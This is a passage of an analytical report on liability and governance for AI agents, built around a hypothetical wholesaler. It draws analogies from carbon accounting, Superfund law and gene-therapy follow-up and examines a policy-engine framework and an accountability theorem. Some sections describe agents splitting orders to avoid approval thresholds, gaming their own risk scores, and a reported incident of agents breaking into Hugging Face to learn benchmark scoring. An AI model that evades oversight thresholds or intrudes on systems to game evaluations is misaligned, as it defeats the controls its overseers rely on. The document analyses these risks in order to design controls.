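Two companies can agree by contract how to share a loss between themselves, but they cannot take away the rights of someone who never accepted their terms. Suppose a fault in the purchasing agent's software makes it delete files on a supplier's server, and restoring the files costs £40,000. The software vendor's terms make the wholesaler solely responsible and require it to indemnify the vendor. Those terms do not remove any rights the supplier has against the vendor.

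The supplier has never seen those terms. It can sue the wholesaler, the vendor or both, and the court will decide under the ordinary law whether each owed the supplier a duty and broke it. If the court orders the vendor to pay, the vendor can claim the money back from the wholesaler under the indemnity, but only as far as the wholesaler can pay. If the wholesaler can afford only £10,000, the vendor bears the other £30,000.

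The terms may still affect the supplier's case as evidence of who configured the agent and who was supposed to check its work, which could help a court decide who was careless. If the supplier had separately agreed to limit its claims against the wholesaler, that agreement could reduce what it recovers. A clear warning on the catalogue might make a stranger's reliance on it unreasonable, but because the stranger read the warning, not because of the vendor's contract.

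Some laws restrict such clauses. Article 15 of the new Product Liability Directive prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability to an injured person by contract. In the United States, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would make user terms unenforceable if they unreasonably restrict the developer's liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. It would also let a deployer ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer could be sued and could pay, unless the deployer was liable for its own conduct.

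### When several companies supply the agents

These rules work best when it is clear whose agent acted. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that they fit badly when one company's agent chooses another's during the work. Suppose the wholesaler's agent passes a task to one company's translation agent, which calls another company's formatting agent, and the final email contains the wrong delivery date. No person chose that combination, and the wholesaler may not know that the formatting agent exists.

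She identifies several legal difficulties. Product law's rules for manufacturers that assemble components assume that the manufacturer chose the components in advance. Employer liability requires someone who authorised the work, but the chain of authority becomes unclear when agents delegate across companies. If a court treats the companies as joint wrongdoers, it still needs evidence of what each contributed, but few systems record the handovers in enough detail. She also argues that AB 316 leaves unclear which of several companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

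The last point is doubtful, because AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, which could include all three companies. Dividing the loss between them is harder, though the EU directive partly settles this for the cases it covers. Where more than one company is liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Articles 9 and 10 let courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules don't help a business that receives a wrong email, because the directive protects only natural persons.

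Srinivasan proposes that lawmakers require a log of every handover between agents, a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. Under one of her options, courts would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. This would give victims an obvious company to sue, but it might discourage developers from letting their agents use outside services, even when those services are better.

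The supplier received an email in the wholesaler's name and has no reason to know which software wrote the delivery date. If the supplier has a valid claim, it can bring that claim against the wholesaler, which will then need the handover records to recover anything from the other companies in the chain.

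## How do other fields limit responsibility for later effects?

Courts usually consider a later effect only after someone has suffered a loss and sued. Other fields have needed rules that work in advance and cover the many effects that never reach court. Greenhouse gas accounting, product life-cycle studies, hazardous-waste law and gene therapy each limit responsibility differently, and each approach has a known weakness.

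### Greenhouse gases: the same tonne in several reports

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a partnership of businesses, governments and non-profit groups, launched in 1998. Its standards help companies count their emissions consistently and find where they can cut them.

A company begins by choosing which operations count as its own. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, lists three approaches: equity share (which follows ownership), financial control and operational control. The company must then apply its choice at every level of the organisation, according to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026). If the wholesaler owns 40% of a warehouse business that emits 1,000 tonnes a year, and another firm controls that business, the wholesaler counts 400 tonnes under equity share and none under either control approach.

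Those 400 tonnes can still be reported, because the Protocol sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from making the goods it buys to using and discarding the goods it sells, and includes the company's share of emissions from investments it does not control. Scope 3 is optional under the Corporate Standard of 2004. Companies that adopt the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, first published in 2011, must account for it and disclose and justify anything they leave out.

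The main reason for a company to count emissions it does not control is that it may still influence them. The furniture retailer IKEA estimated that the appliances and lights it sold would cause about 6 million tonnes of emissions in use, compared with about 800,000 tonnes a year from its own operations and purchased energy. IKEA does not control how customers use their appliances, but it can sell more efficient fridges, and it set a target to do so.

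This approach leads to double counting. In an example from the standard, a mining company emits 5 tonnes while producing coal, and a power station emits 100 tonnes by burning it. A utility buys the electricity and supplies it to a customer. Each of the four companies reports 105 tonnes across its three scopes, so adding up their reports gives 420 tonnes, four times the amount emitted. However, each company has a figure for all the emissions it might help to reduce.

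The Protocol also asks companies to forecast later emissions. If a carmaker sells a million cars that should last ten years, it reports all ten years of their expected emissions in the year of sale and doesn't have to track individual cars. The drawback is that a car built to last 15 years looks 50% worse than one built to last ten, if both emit the same amount each year. GHG Protocol acknowledges this and advises companies to publish product lifetimes alongside the totals. Forecasts can also be very uncertain. The bank Citi estimated the lifetime emissions of one power project it financed at 8.7 million tonnes if the plant ran for 30 years, and 17.4 million if it ran for 60.

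Another weakness is that companies have a lot of freedom over what to exclude. Drafts under discussion, which are not yet in force, would reduce this freedom. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) would abolish the equity-share approach, require scope 3 reporting and limit exclusions to 1% of scope 1 and 1% of scope 2. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) would require companies to include at least 95% of the scope 3 emissions that the rules cover. In July 2026 GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The final version is expected in late 2028, according to Energy Advice Hub's *GHG Protocol and ISO move closer to a unified carbon accounting standard*.

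### Life-cycle assessment: leaving out the small flows

A life-cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. The analyst has to stop tracing inputs somewhere, because every input has inputs of its own. A paper cup needs a machine, the machine needs steel, and the steelworks needs more machines. ISO 14044, the international standard for these studies, lets analysts omit small flows of material and energy if they state their criteria.

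*Cut-off criteria* (Inaba, 2026) explains that analysts can decide whether to leave a flow out of a study based on its mass, energy or environmental significance. When a study compares products, the analyst should also test whether the omissions affect the result.

A simple version of the rule excludes every input below 1% of the total. In the university exercise *Task 2. Cut-off Rules*, Albo Sánchez, Domínguez Ramos and colleagues have students apply 1% limits to the mass and energy that go into a fictitious steel widget. The rule works well if a product has a few large inputs and a handful of tiny ones. But if a coffee machine has three large inputs that make up 58% of its impact and 60 small parts that contribute 0.7% each, the analyst leaves out all 60 parts, which together make up 42% of the total.

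The remedy is to cap the total omitted. With a 5% cap, the analyst could omit seven of the small parts (4.9%) and would have to include the other 53. Under the draft scope 3 rule, a company could likewise exclude whole activities or categories, but its exclusions together could not exceed 5% of the emissions it has to report (GHG Protocol, 2025).

Both kinds of limit require some estimate of the total, since a flow's share can't be calculated without one. Inaba notes that databases now offer substitute data for flows that analysts would once have left out, which helps. The omissions can still be large. In 2000, Manfred Lenzen estimated that conventional life-cycle studies could miss around half of the impact of some products because they stopped too early in the supply chain.

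Mass can also be a poor guide to harm. Sulphur hexafluoride, a gas used in electrical equipment, warms the climate about 23,500 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. Ten grams of it make up only 0.1% of the mass of a ten-kilogram device, but if they leak, they have the same warming effect as 235 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Environmental significance is therefore a separate criterion.

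The wholesaler could make the same mistakes when judging its agent's errors. If it ignored every error that cost a supplier less than £50, and the agent's errors cost 1,000 suppliers £20 each, it would ignore £20,000 of harm.

### Hazardous waste: liability after the handover

In the late 1970s, residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, learned that they lived beside a chemical dump. Its owner had covered it and handed over the land in 1953. Congress responded in 1980 with the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), often called Superfund. One of its aims is to make those who produced the waste, rather than the public, pay for cleaning it up.

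The law covers several groups, including the owners of contaminated sites, but the most relevant here is "arrangers". Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Narrows Hazardous Waste Liability* (2009) quotes the statute, which covers anyone who "by contract, agreement, or otherwise arranged for disposal or treatment" of their hazardous substances at somebody else's site. A factory that paid a reputable haulier to remove its waste can therefore be liable decades later if the dump leaks. The government does not have to prove carelessness, and it can demand the whole cost from any one liable party if the harm cannot be divided.

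The government's time limit for recovering its costs generally runs from the clean-up work, not from the disposal of the waste. In *United States v. Pesses* (1992), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, the government sought all its costs from companies that had sold or sent scrap to a site, and a ruling that they would be liable for future costs.

Distance does little to limit responsibility. A smelter in Canada discharged slag into the Columbia River until 1995, and the river carried it into the United States. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, let a case against the smelter's owner proceed under CERCLA, the US hazardous-waste cleanup law, because the waste had come to rest on the American side.

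The best-known complaint about the law is that it can make a minor participant pay for nearly everything. In *Burlington Northern* (2009), a chemical distributor in California had spilled pesticides over many years and gone out of business. The oil company Shell had sold it some of the chemicals, and two railway companies had leased it part of the land. After an appeals court held Shell and the railways liable for almost the entire clean-up, Shell's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the law imposed "potentially crippling liability" on businesses with the most "attenuated connection" to any harm.

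The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Shell was not an arranger because knowing that some of its product would spill during delivery is not the same as intending to dispose of it. It also accepted the trial judge's way of dividing the cost. The railways' land made up 19% of the site, the distributor had leased that land for 45% of the time it operated at the site, and the chemicals spilled on the land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination that needed cleaning up. Multiplying the three gives about 6%, which the judge raised by half to 9% to allow for error. The governments had spent about $8 million by 1998, so the railways' share of that would be about $720,000.

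The decision makes it easier to limit a small party's share, but it can still be hard to tell who counts as an arranger. According to JD Supra, a company that sells a useful product is not liable even if the product ends up at a contaminated site, and courts have struggled to tell such sales from disposals. This rule gives a company with unwanted chemicals a reason to call the transaction a sale.

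The government can also settle early with a party whose waste was minor in both quantity and toxicity. The party usually pays its estimated share, plus a premium in case the clean-up costs more than expected, and the government agrees not to pursue it again for the same site.

### Gene therapy: follow-up for as long as the product may act

Most drugs leave the body. If half of a dose disappears each day, about 3% remains after five days, so a short follow-up may be enough to catch most side effects. Some gene therapies instead use a modified virus to insert a new gene into the DNA of the patient's cells, and when those cells divide, their descendants inherit it. An insertion in the wrong place can cause cancer years later. In two early trials, in Paris and London, doctors treated 20 boys who had been born without a working immune system. Five developed leukaemia between two and six years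 after treatment.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, published guidance on long-term follow-up of gene therapy patients in January 2020. It recommends up to 15 years of follow-up for vectors that insert themselves into DNA and for products that edit genes, and up to five years for adeno-associated virus vectors, which mostly stay outside the patient's chromosomes. The company running the trial should have doctors examine patients at least once a year for the first five years. After that, yearly contact by telephone or questionnaire may be enough. If early studies show that a product neither persists nor alters DNA, the company may not need long-term follow-up.

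Long follow-up has proved useful in gene therapy. By 2024, 7 of the 67 children who had received one gene therapy for a rare brain disease in clinical trials had developed blood cancers. Doctors diagnosed one child 92 months after treatment, nearly three years after a five-year follow-up would have ended.

The main weakness of follow-up is that people drop out. They move, change their telephone number or grow tired of the questions, and children become adults who never agreed to take part. If 5% of the remaining patients drop out each year, the share left after 15 years is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The trial then has the least information about the late harms it was meant to find. The company may also run out of money before the 15 years are over. Follow-up also only detects harm. It may help a doctor catch a cancer earlier, but it doesn't remove the inserted gene.

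### Design choices the rules share

| Rule | What limits responsibility | What the responsible party must do | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas accounting | The value chain, minus disclosed exclusions | Report an estimate | The report, which already includes expected future emissions |
| Life-cycle assessment | Stated cut-off criteria | Count the flow in the study | Completion of the study |
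| Arranger liability | Whether the party arranged the disposal | Clean up or pay | A settlement, or a time limit that usually runs from the clean-up |
| Gene-therapy follow-up | The patients treated and how long the product may act | Examine or contact patients and report harm | Up to 15 years after treatment |

The rules are easier to accept because most of them separate reporting from paying. Reporting the power station's 100 tonnes does not make the mining company owe anyone money, and a company does not admit liability by reporting a patient's leukaemia. CERCLA's arranger liability is a payment rule, but the act has a separate duty to report spills. If companies had to pay for every effect they reported, they would have good reason to look for as few as possible.

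This separation also makes double counting tolerable, because overlapping figures do little damage when they are only for information. If a government charged £50 for every tonne in the coal example's four reports, however, it would collect £21,000 for emissions that should cost £5,250. CERCLA allows the government to pursue several companies for the whole cost of a clean-up, but not to recover the same cost twice. Explanations of the supplier's missing £6,200 can likewise overlap, but payments for it should not. The wholesaler and its partner can therefore both record the wrong price of paper cups without deciding who will bear the loss. That is better than each assuming that the other has recorded it.

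How long a duty lasts depends on how long the effect may persist, much more than on how long the original activity took. An infusion of modified cells may take less than an hour and lead to 15 years of follow-up. The carmaker can make one forecast because the differences between a million cars largely average out, but the gene-therapy company has to keep checking because the harm is rare, serious and specific to each patient. A forecast may be enough for the wholesaler's minor price errors, but not for a standing order that could renew for years.

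### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The biggest difference is that agents' effects have no common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a power station or a car, and analysts can convert other gases into the same unit. This lets a company add up its emissions, rank them and show that it has covered 95% of the total.

The wholesaler cannot do this with a wrong account number, a leaked price and an email that led a supplier to hire staff. Counting effects would not help. Suppose the agent edited 10,000 records, sent 200 emails, placed one standing order and published one file. The edits are 98% of the total, so a company required to follow up only 95% of the agent's effects could ignore every email, the order and the file.

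Financial loss is a partial measure of harm. It works for misdirected payments and spoiled goods, but a company that counted only financial loss would record almost no harm from the blog post that attacked Scott Shambaugh, or from somebody's medical history appearing online.

Effects are also often unmeasured. IKEA could estimate the emissions from its lamps by multiplying their power, hours of use and expected lifetime by the average emissions per unit of electricity. Such averages are based on decades of measurement. Nobody has a comparable figure for the average harm caused by an agent's mistaken email, and one cannot be derived from the incident reports described earlier.

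Agents' effects are also more varied than those of gene therapy. Gene-therapy doctors know which patients to contact and which illnesses to look for. The wholesaler knows whom it emailed, but not everyone who downloaded its catalogue, and the agent's next task may have a type of effect the company has never seen.

Information also differs from waste because people can copy it. If a factory sends away ten barrels of solvent, the total stays at ten barrels however many dumps it ends up in, and investigators can compare the amount sent with the amount they find. But strangers can easily copy a price list any number of times. Dividing responsibility by volume, as the judge did with the railways, would make little sense, because the original file may be a tiny fraction of the copies in circulation even though they all came from it.

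Despite these differences, an organisation could borrow the rules for one type of effect at a time. Small pricing errors can reasonably be measured in pounds, so the wholesaler could decide not to pursue individual errors as long as the total stayed below a fixed sum. For disclosed medical records, no number of small cases would be safe to ignore, so the gene-therapy approach of contacting each affected person is a better model.

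## Can a governance unit be sound if it misses some consequences?

The wholesaler can't apply a rule about price errors or leaked records until it knows which piece of work the rule covers. Carbon accountants start from a company and gene-therapy doctors from a patient, but the wholesaler has to choose its governance unit, and any unit it chooses will leave out some consequences.

A governance unit can be sound even if it misses some consequences, but it has to support the work people do with it, and the organisation needs another way to catch what it leaves out. A company's financial year also misses some consequences. Customers return goods in May that they bought in March, but accounts to 31 March are still useful because accountants have rules for effects that fall after that date, such as setting money aside for expected refunds.

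### What makes a unit usable

A usable unit has five properties. It is identifiable, meaning that two managers reading the same logs would agree on which actions belong to it. It has a named owner, somebody has the power to stop it, it leaves evidence, and a person who took no part in the work can review that evidence.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends controls that provide most of these properties. Researchers at the Gradient Institute in Australia wrote the report for the Australian government. The controls include an identifier for each running copy of an agent, a named owner for each identifier, a log of the whole chain of actions, and reviewers who can pause work or roll it back. The report also suggests testing reviewers by adding known errors to the approval queue. If the wholesaler planted 20 false account numbers among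 the real changes and the reviewer caught 12, it could expect her to miss many real errors too.

Operation OP-317 could have all five properties and still miss the partner's café contract. The purchasing manager owns the operation but has never heard of the cafés. Stopping the agent would not affect the contract. The logs end when the partner downloads the catalogue, so a reviewer could read every line without learning that the contract exists. McCann's gate would not record the contract either, because the agent did not sign it. This gap is possible because the five properties describe the unit, and coverage also depends on what other people do with its results.

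A governance unit that covered every consequence, such as "everything that follows from our use of AI", would fail because nobody could list its contents, stop it or review it.

### Five candidate units

| Unit | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Blocking a forbidden step before it happens | Harm from a combination of permitted steps |
| Execution path | Judging a step in the light of earlier steps in the same run | Anything after the run ends, and totals across runs |
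| Agent | Managing permissions and spotting trends over months | Harm that arises in hand-offs between agents |
| Operation | Following one request through sub-agents and scheduled jobs | Build-up across requests, and much of what outsiders do |
| Whole system | Testing, budgeting and deciding whether to switch it off | Individual cases, and other companies' systems |

Kaptein and colleagues set out a formal case for the execution path. They define a policy as a function:

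π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P is its path so far, and s* is its proposed next action. Σ is a shared record of facts about all the company's agents, such as which ones have read confidential data. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. A separate program, the policy engine, calculates it before the action happens, then allows, pauses or blocks the action.

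One of the paper's example policies scores any message that leaves the company. The score is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched, divided by the highest value on the scale. Suppose the wholesaler uses a scale of 5 and rates supplier addresses 1 and bank details 4. An email scores 0.2 if the agent has read only addresses, and an identical email scores 0.8 if it has read bank details. Ordinary access control considers only the agent and the type of action, so it would treat the two emails alike.

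When several policies apply, the engine combines their scores as v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is the probability that the action breaks at least one of them if the policies are independent. Twenty policies that each return 0.03 give a combined score of about 0.46, so the engine might block an action that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that current scores are closer to ratings of seriousness than to probabilities, because nobody yet has enough records of real violations to calibrate them.

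The company then sets a risk budget, B, for the expected number of tasks that violate a policy across all its agents. If B is 0.1, 50 tasks that each finish with a score of 0.002 use it up. This extends the framework beyond a single path, but only to violations of written policies. A misread account number breaks no such policy, so it would add nothing to the total.

Each path ends when the task succeeds or fails, so it excludes November's delivery under the standing order. The framework also leaves open how much of a sub-agent's record should count towards the agent that called it. If the purchasing agent writes a script that edits all 10,000 records and runs it as one step, the engine detects only one step. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such scripts in an environment that reveals each command. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

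The path is therefore a good unit for deciding whether to allow the next action. The operation is better for following up, because it includes delegated and scheduled work. A company can use both, since each operation contains one or more paths.

### Harm that builds up across runs

Suppose an agent reviews the wholesaler's standing orders every week and may change each one by up to 3% without approval. One supplier often delivers a little late, so the agent cuts its order by 3% every week for 26 weeks. The order is then about 45% of its original size (0.97²⁶), and the supplier may have to lay off staff.

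No run broke a rule, so if each weekly review counts as its own operation, someone checking actions, paths or operations will find only 26 small, permitted cuts. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that agents can drift in this way and propose tracking each agent's scores over many runs, but that would not help here because every run would score zero. A rule that limited each order to a 10% change from its size six months earlier would catch the drift after about four weeks.

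### Splitting a task to stay below a threshold

Suppose any order above £5,000 needs the purchasing manager's approval, and an agent is asked to buy £18,000 of boxes. It places four orders of £4,500. It may not be evading the rule, since the supplier may limit the size of each order. All four orders would pass a check on single actions, but the manager would have to approve them if the check covered the operation's total.

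The operation fails if four requests arrive on different days, because each then contains only one order. The wholesaler would need a running total for each supplier. American banks face a similar problem. They have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so they add together a customer's transactions on the same day, and splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime.

Adding up orders over any fixed period leaves a gap too. If the wholesaler adds up orders over 30 days, an agent that orders £4,900 of boxes every 31 days can spend £58,800 in a year without review. A second, annual limit would close most of that gap.

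Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores might learn to choose paths that each score low but together achieve something prohibited. In March 2026 they thought it reasonable to assume that current agents did not do this. That assumption has looked weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, mainly to learn how their benchmark was scored. Companies should probably avoid showing agents the exact thresholds.

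### Harm that several companies' agents cause together

Suppose a haulier has 120 delivery slots a day and allows free cancellation until the evening before. The agents of three wholesalers each reserve 40 slots as a precaution, then cancel 20. A food bank that tries to book before the cancellations finds nothing available, although 60 slots go unused.

Each wholesaler's logs contain a permitted booking and cancellation, so even a unit covering all of one wholesaler's systems would miss the shortage. Any of the three could have freed some slots by booking only what it needed, whereas removing one company made no difference to the regional price rise. But no wholesaler could see from its own records that booking less would help. The haulier could, and it could also solve the problem by charging for late cancellation.

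There is evidence that software at separate companies can cause harm in this way. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36%, which would take a margin of 10 cents a litre to 13.6 cents. The programs had no way to communicate with each other. They were not language-model agents, so the effect may differ in size for such agents, but the study shows that competitors' software can push up prices without anyone agreeing to it.

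Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. No single step is decisive, so investigators can attribute the harm only to the whole set of agents. Better logs would help them recognise such a case, but would not identify a single agent responsible.

### Where one organisation's reach ends

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

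| Tier | Who governs the agents | Why one side trusts the other | Limit of one organisation's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | It knows where every agent came from | It can change or stop any agent |
| Federated | Each organisation governs its own agents under shared rules | An agreement or a platform stands behind each participant | It cannot inspect the others' agents or undo a completed deal alone |
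| Open | No shared authority | Only what it can verify | It cannot hold the other side to any rule |

In the singular tier, the wholesaler can fix a fault between its purchasing agent and its email sub-agent by itself, for example by requiring a form with fixed fields instead of a free-text message. In the federated tier, it might trade through an online marketplace whose rules bind every seller, though it cannot impose those rules on others itself. The rules can define terms such as "delivery" and set a cooling-off period. The marketplace's software can keep a shared log to which each company adds signed records of its own agents' actions.

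Some controls can exist only at a level shared by many organisations. Algorithmic trading contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash, which temporarily cut the value of American shares by roughly $1 trillion. A trading firm could switch off its own program, but stopping the wider feedback required a pause across the market. Reid and colleagues recommend similar circuit breakers for marketplaces where many agents respond to the same signals.

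In the open tier, the advice to organisations is to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. A company can restrict its agent to a few safe actions, as a shop might with a chatbot that only answers questions from its catalogue. Or it can let the agent act more freely but deal only with other agents that follow the same voluntary standards, and check that they do.

An organisation can move to a different tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues describe moving between tiers as the organisation's own choice, but warn that a system designed for human customers changes character when a customer starts using an agent. If one of the wholesaler's suppliers connects an agent to its inbox, the purchasing agent is then dealing with software the wholesaler does not govern. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by asking suppliers to tell it when they automate their replies.

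The tiers also describe an operation's reach over agents, which is narrower than its reach over consequences. The purchasing operation was in the singular tier when it sent £6,200 to a stranger, because the wholesaler ran every agent involved. Reid and colleagues concentrate on interactions between agents, so their work is less useful when a person downloads a file or acts on an email. The framework also covers arrangements that are still uncommon. The companies they consulted in 2026 seldom connected agents by design, and some of their examples of federated systems still have a human on one side.

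### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that some systems of people and AI agents make a complete and fair division of responsibility impossible. In their model, each person and AI agent receives a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. They require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
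| Attributability | Only participants whose actions affected the outcome have a share |
| Foreseeability Bound | Nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and did |
| Non-Vacuity | At least one participant's share reaches a set minimum, τ |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

The theorem applies only if a feedback cycle includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, the purchasing agent proposes orders, the manager edits them, and the agent uses her edits to adjust its next proposals. If she reviews the orders but the agent never receives her edits, there is no cycle and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agent is.

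Tibebu and Shemtaga measure two kinds of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how far the agent's beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. They multiply the two for each AI agent that belongs to such a cycle and call the lowest product Λ. They argue that nobody in the cycle can have a probability above 1 − Λ of foreseeing an outcome that arises from the cycle itself.

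The rest is arithmetic. Let |C_min| be the number of participants in the smallest cycle. Attributability rules out shares for anyone outside it, so the total can be at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when:

Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

With only the manager and the agent in the cycle, the threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the agent's executive autonomy is 0.8 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.75, Λ is 0.6. Neither participant's share can exceed 0.4, so at least 20% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. If executive autonomy falls to 0.6, Λ is 0.45 and the shares can total up to 1.1, so the manager and the agent can divide all of the responsibility between them.

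Tibebu and Shemtaga work through a clinic in which a doctor, a diagnostic model and a treatment model form a cycle. The clinic's Λ is 0.175, well below the threshold of about 0.667. A trading system with the same threshold has a Λ of 0.621. When they raise the trading system's autonomy until Λ reaches 0.700, 10% of the responsibility has no owner. They chose these autonomy values for illustration and did not measure them in real systems.

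They also generated 3,000 artificial systems, each with five people and five AI agents, and gave them random autonomy scores and connections. Every system above the threshold had unallocated responsibility, and no system below it did. This was almost guaranteed, because they calculated the unallocated part as 1 − |C_min| × (1 − Λ), which is positive only above the threshold. They say the experiments test the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real systems.

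The reported results are also hard to reconcile with the sampling the paper describes. The threshold is at least 0.5, and the product of two random scores exceeds 0.5 about 15% of the time, so all five agents would exceed 0.5 in about one system in 12,000. In networks this densely connected, nearly all the agents would be in a cycle, so the 3,000 systems should include about one above the threshold, or none. Yet the paper reports an average unallocated share for such systems at each of three levels of connection.

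### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

Tibebu and Shemtaga's limit on foresight depends on the doubtful inference that a participant with limited information about an autonomous agent's behaviour can give the outcome only a limited probability. People can often predict common events without special information. If a haulier is late in 90% of weeks, the manager can predict a late delivery with 90% confidence while knowing nothing else about next week. One formula in the paper's appendix includes this base rate, but the main result leaves it out, so the theorem's limit can be wrong for common outcomes.

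Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. Suppose three colleagues plan deliveries, and each can foresee only a 5% chance of a shortage. The Foreseeability Bound limits their combined responsibility to 15%, so Completeness fails even though no AI is involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this in their proof for systems below the threshold by assuming that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1. Ordinary judgements do not limit responsibility by probability in this way. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend may have only a 5% chance of crashing, but people would not limit their responsibility for a crash to 5%.

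The theorem does not cover joint and several liability, under which each company can owe the whole loss, because the obligations are not shares that add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept this and cite the doctrine as a precedent for the distributed accountability they think highly autonomous systems need. They also suggest giving responsibility to groups, but leave the details to a later paper. The drawback is that a company may have to pay for more than it could have foreseen, which the Foreseeability Bound was meant to prevent.

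The theorem also doesn't apply to Bovens's remedy of holding the company to account as a single actor, because the model gives shares to people and AI agents but leaves out the organisation that employs the people and runs the agents. In the clinic, two of the three participants are programs, so a division that satisfies all four axioms could give most of the responsibility to software that cannot pay anyone or explain what it did.

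Adding eight more people to the manager's review would be more likely to create the problem of many hands, even though the threshold of 0.9 for a cycle of ten makes accountability appear easier. Non-Vacuity offers some protection against this, since a minimum share of 0.2 would lower the threshold to 0.8.

The autonomy scores would be difficult to estimate. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest comparing an agent's predictions with its supervisor's, which few companies record, and studying which of the agent's past actions the supervisor approved. They calculate that an error of δ in each score can cause an error of up to 2δ in Λ. The trading system is only 0.046 below the threshold, so errors of more than 0.023 would make it uncertain which side of the threshold the system is on.

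Executive autonomy may not have a settled value for a language-model agent. Under the formula, an action counts as approved if the supervisor would choose it with a probability above 1/(2|A|), where |A| is the number of available actions. For an agent with ten possible actions, that threshold is 5%. An agent that writes emails has a practically unlimited number of possible actions, so the value depends on how they are counted.

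Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that audits and oversight boards cannot solve the problem while autonomy stays the same. That follows from their definitions, but showing the manager the information the agent has would lower the agent's epistemic autonomy and might bring the system below the threshold. Their point about feedback is more useful than the exact threshold. If an agent adapts to its reviewer, her approval gradually becomes weaker evidence that its work is good. The wholesaler could keep the agent from learning from her edits until someone else has checked a sample of its work.

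### Nested and overlapping units

If no single unit catches everything, a company can use several at once. Having several centres of authority that operate at once is called polycentric governance, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known argument for it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for long periods without a central authority or private ownership of the whole resource. In Valencia, for example, farmers on each irrigation canal chose officials to oversee its water, and a court of officials from several canals settled disputes. Ostrom found that successful large systems often had several layers of organisation, with small groups handling local matters and wider bodies handling matters that involved more than one group.

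The haulier's delivery slots are a shared resource of this kind. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models drew on a shared fishery, pasture or other limited resource. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint would work, because a company that limits its own agents loses out to companies that don't. They recommend shared controls such as quotas, prices and automatic pauses.

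The same approach can work inside one company. Reid and colleagues allow an "organisation" to be a division or a team, so two departments whose agents affect each other could agree shared rules without creating one large unit. The wholesaler might arrange its units like this:

| Unit | Owner | What the owner looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Action and path | Head of IT | Steps that the rules forbid, before they happen |
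| Operation | Purchasing manager | Effects of one request, including scheduled work |
| Agent | The agent's named owner | Drift over many requests |
| Supplier | Finance director | Split orders and large changes in total spending |
| Marketplace or trade association | Its governing body | Effects that several companies cause together |

The supplier row overlaps the others because one supplier may deal with several agents and many operations. The overlap is deliberate, because the finance director would notice the 26 weekly cuts even if the agent's owner did not. As with carbon reports, two people can record the same effect without anybody paying for it twice.

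The objection to wider, overlapping units is that they blur ownership. When five people could act, each may assume that another will. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of errors. Three such reviewers working independently would miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But if each relies on the others and catches only 40%, together they would miss about 22% (0.6³), slightly more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss, at three times the cost.

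This is a good reason not to give several people the same job. The objection is weaker if each owner looks for something different and the company decides in advance who leads when two find the same problem. The purchasing manager could lead on any effect that traces back to a single operation, and the finance director on everything else. Anyone could still raise an alarm or stop an agent in an emergency.

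Nesting is much harder outside the company. Ostrom's successful communities usually had clear membership, monitored their members and penalised those who broke the rules. A marketplace can copy some of this by checking who its sellers are and suspending those that misbehave. On the open internet, a company whose agent is banned can return under another name, so penalties will have little effect until agents have identities that their owners cannot easily replace.

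## When can an organisation close an operation?

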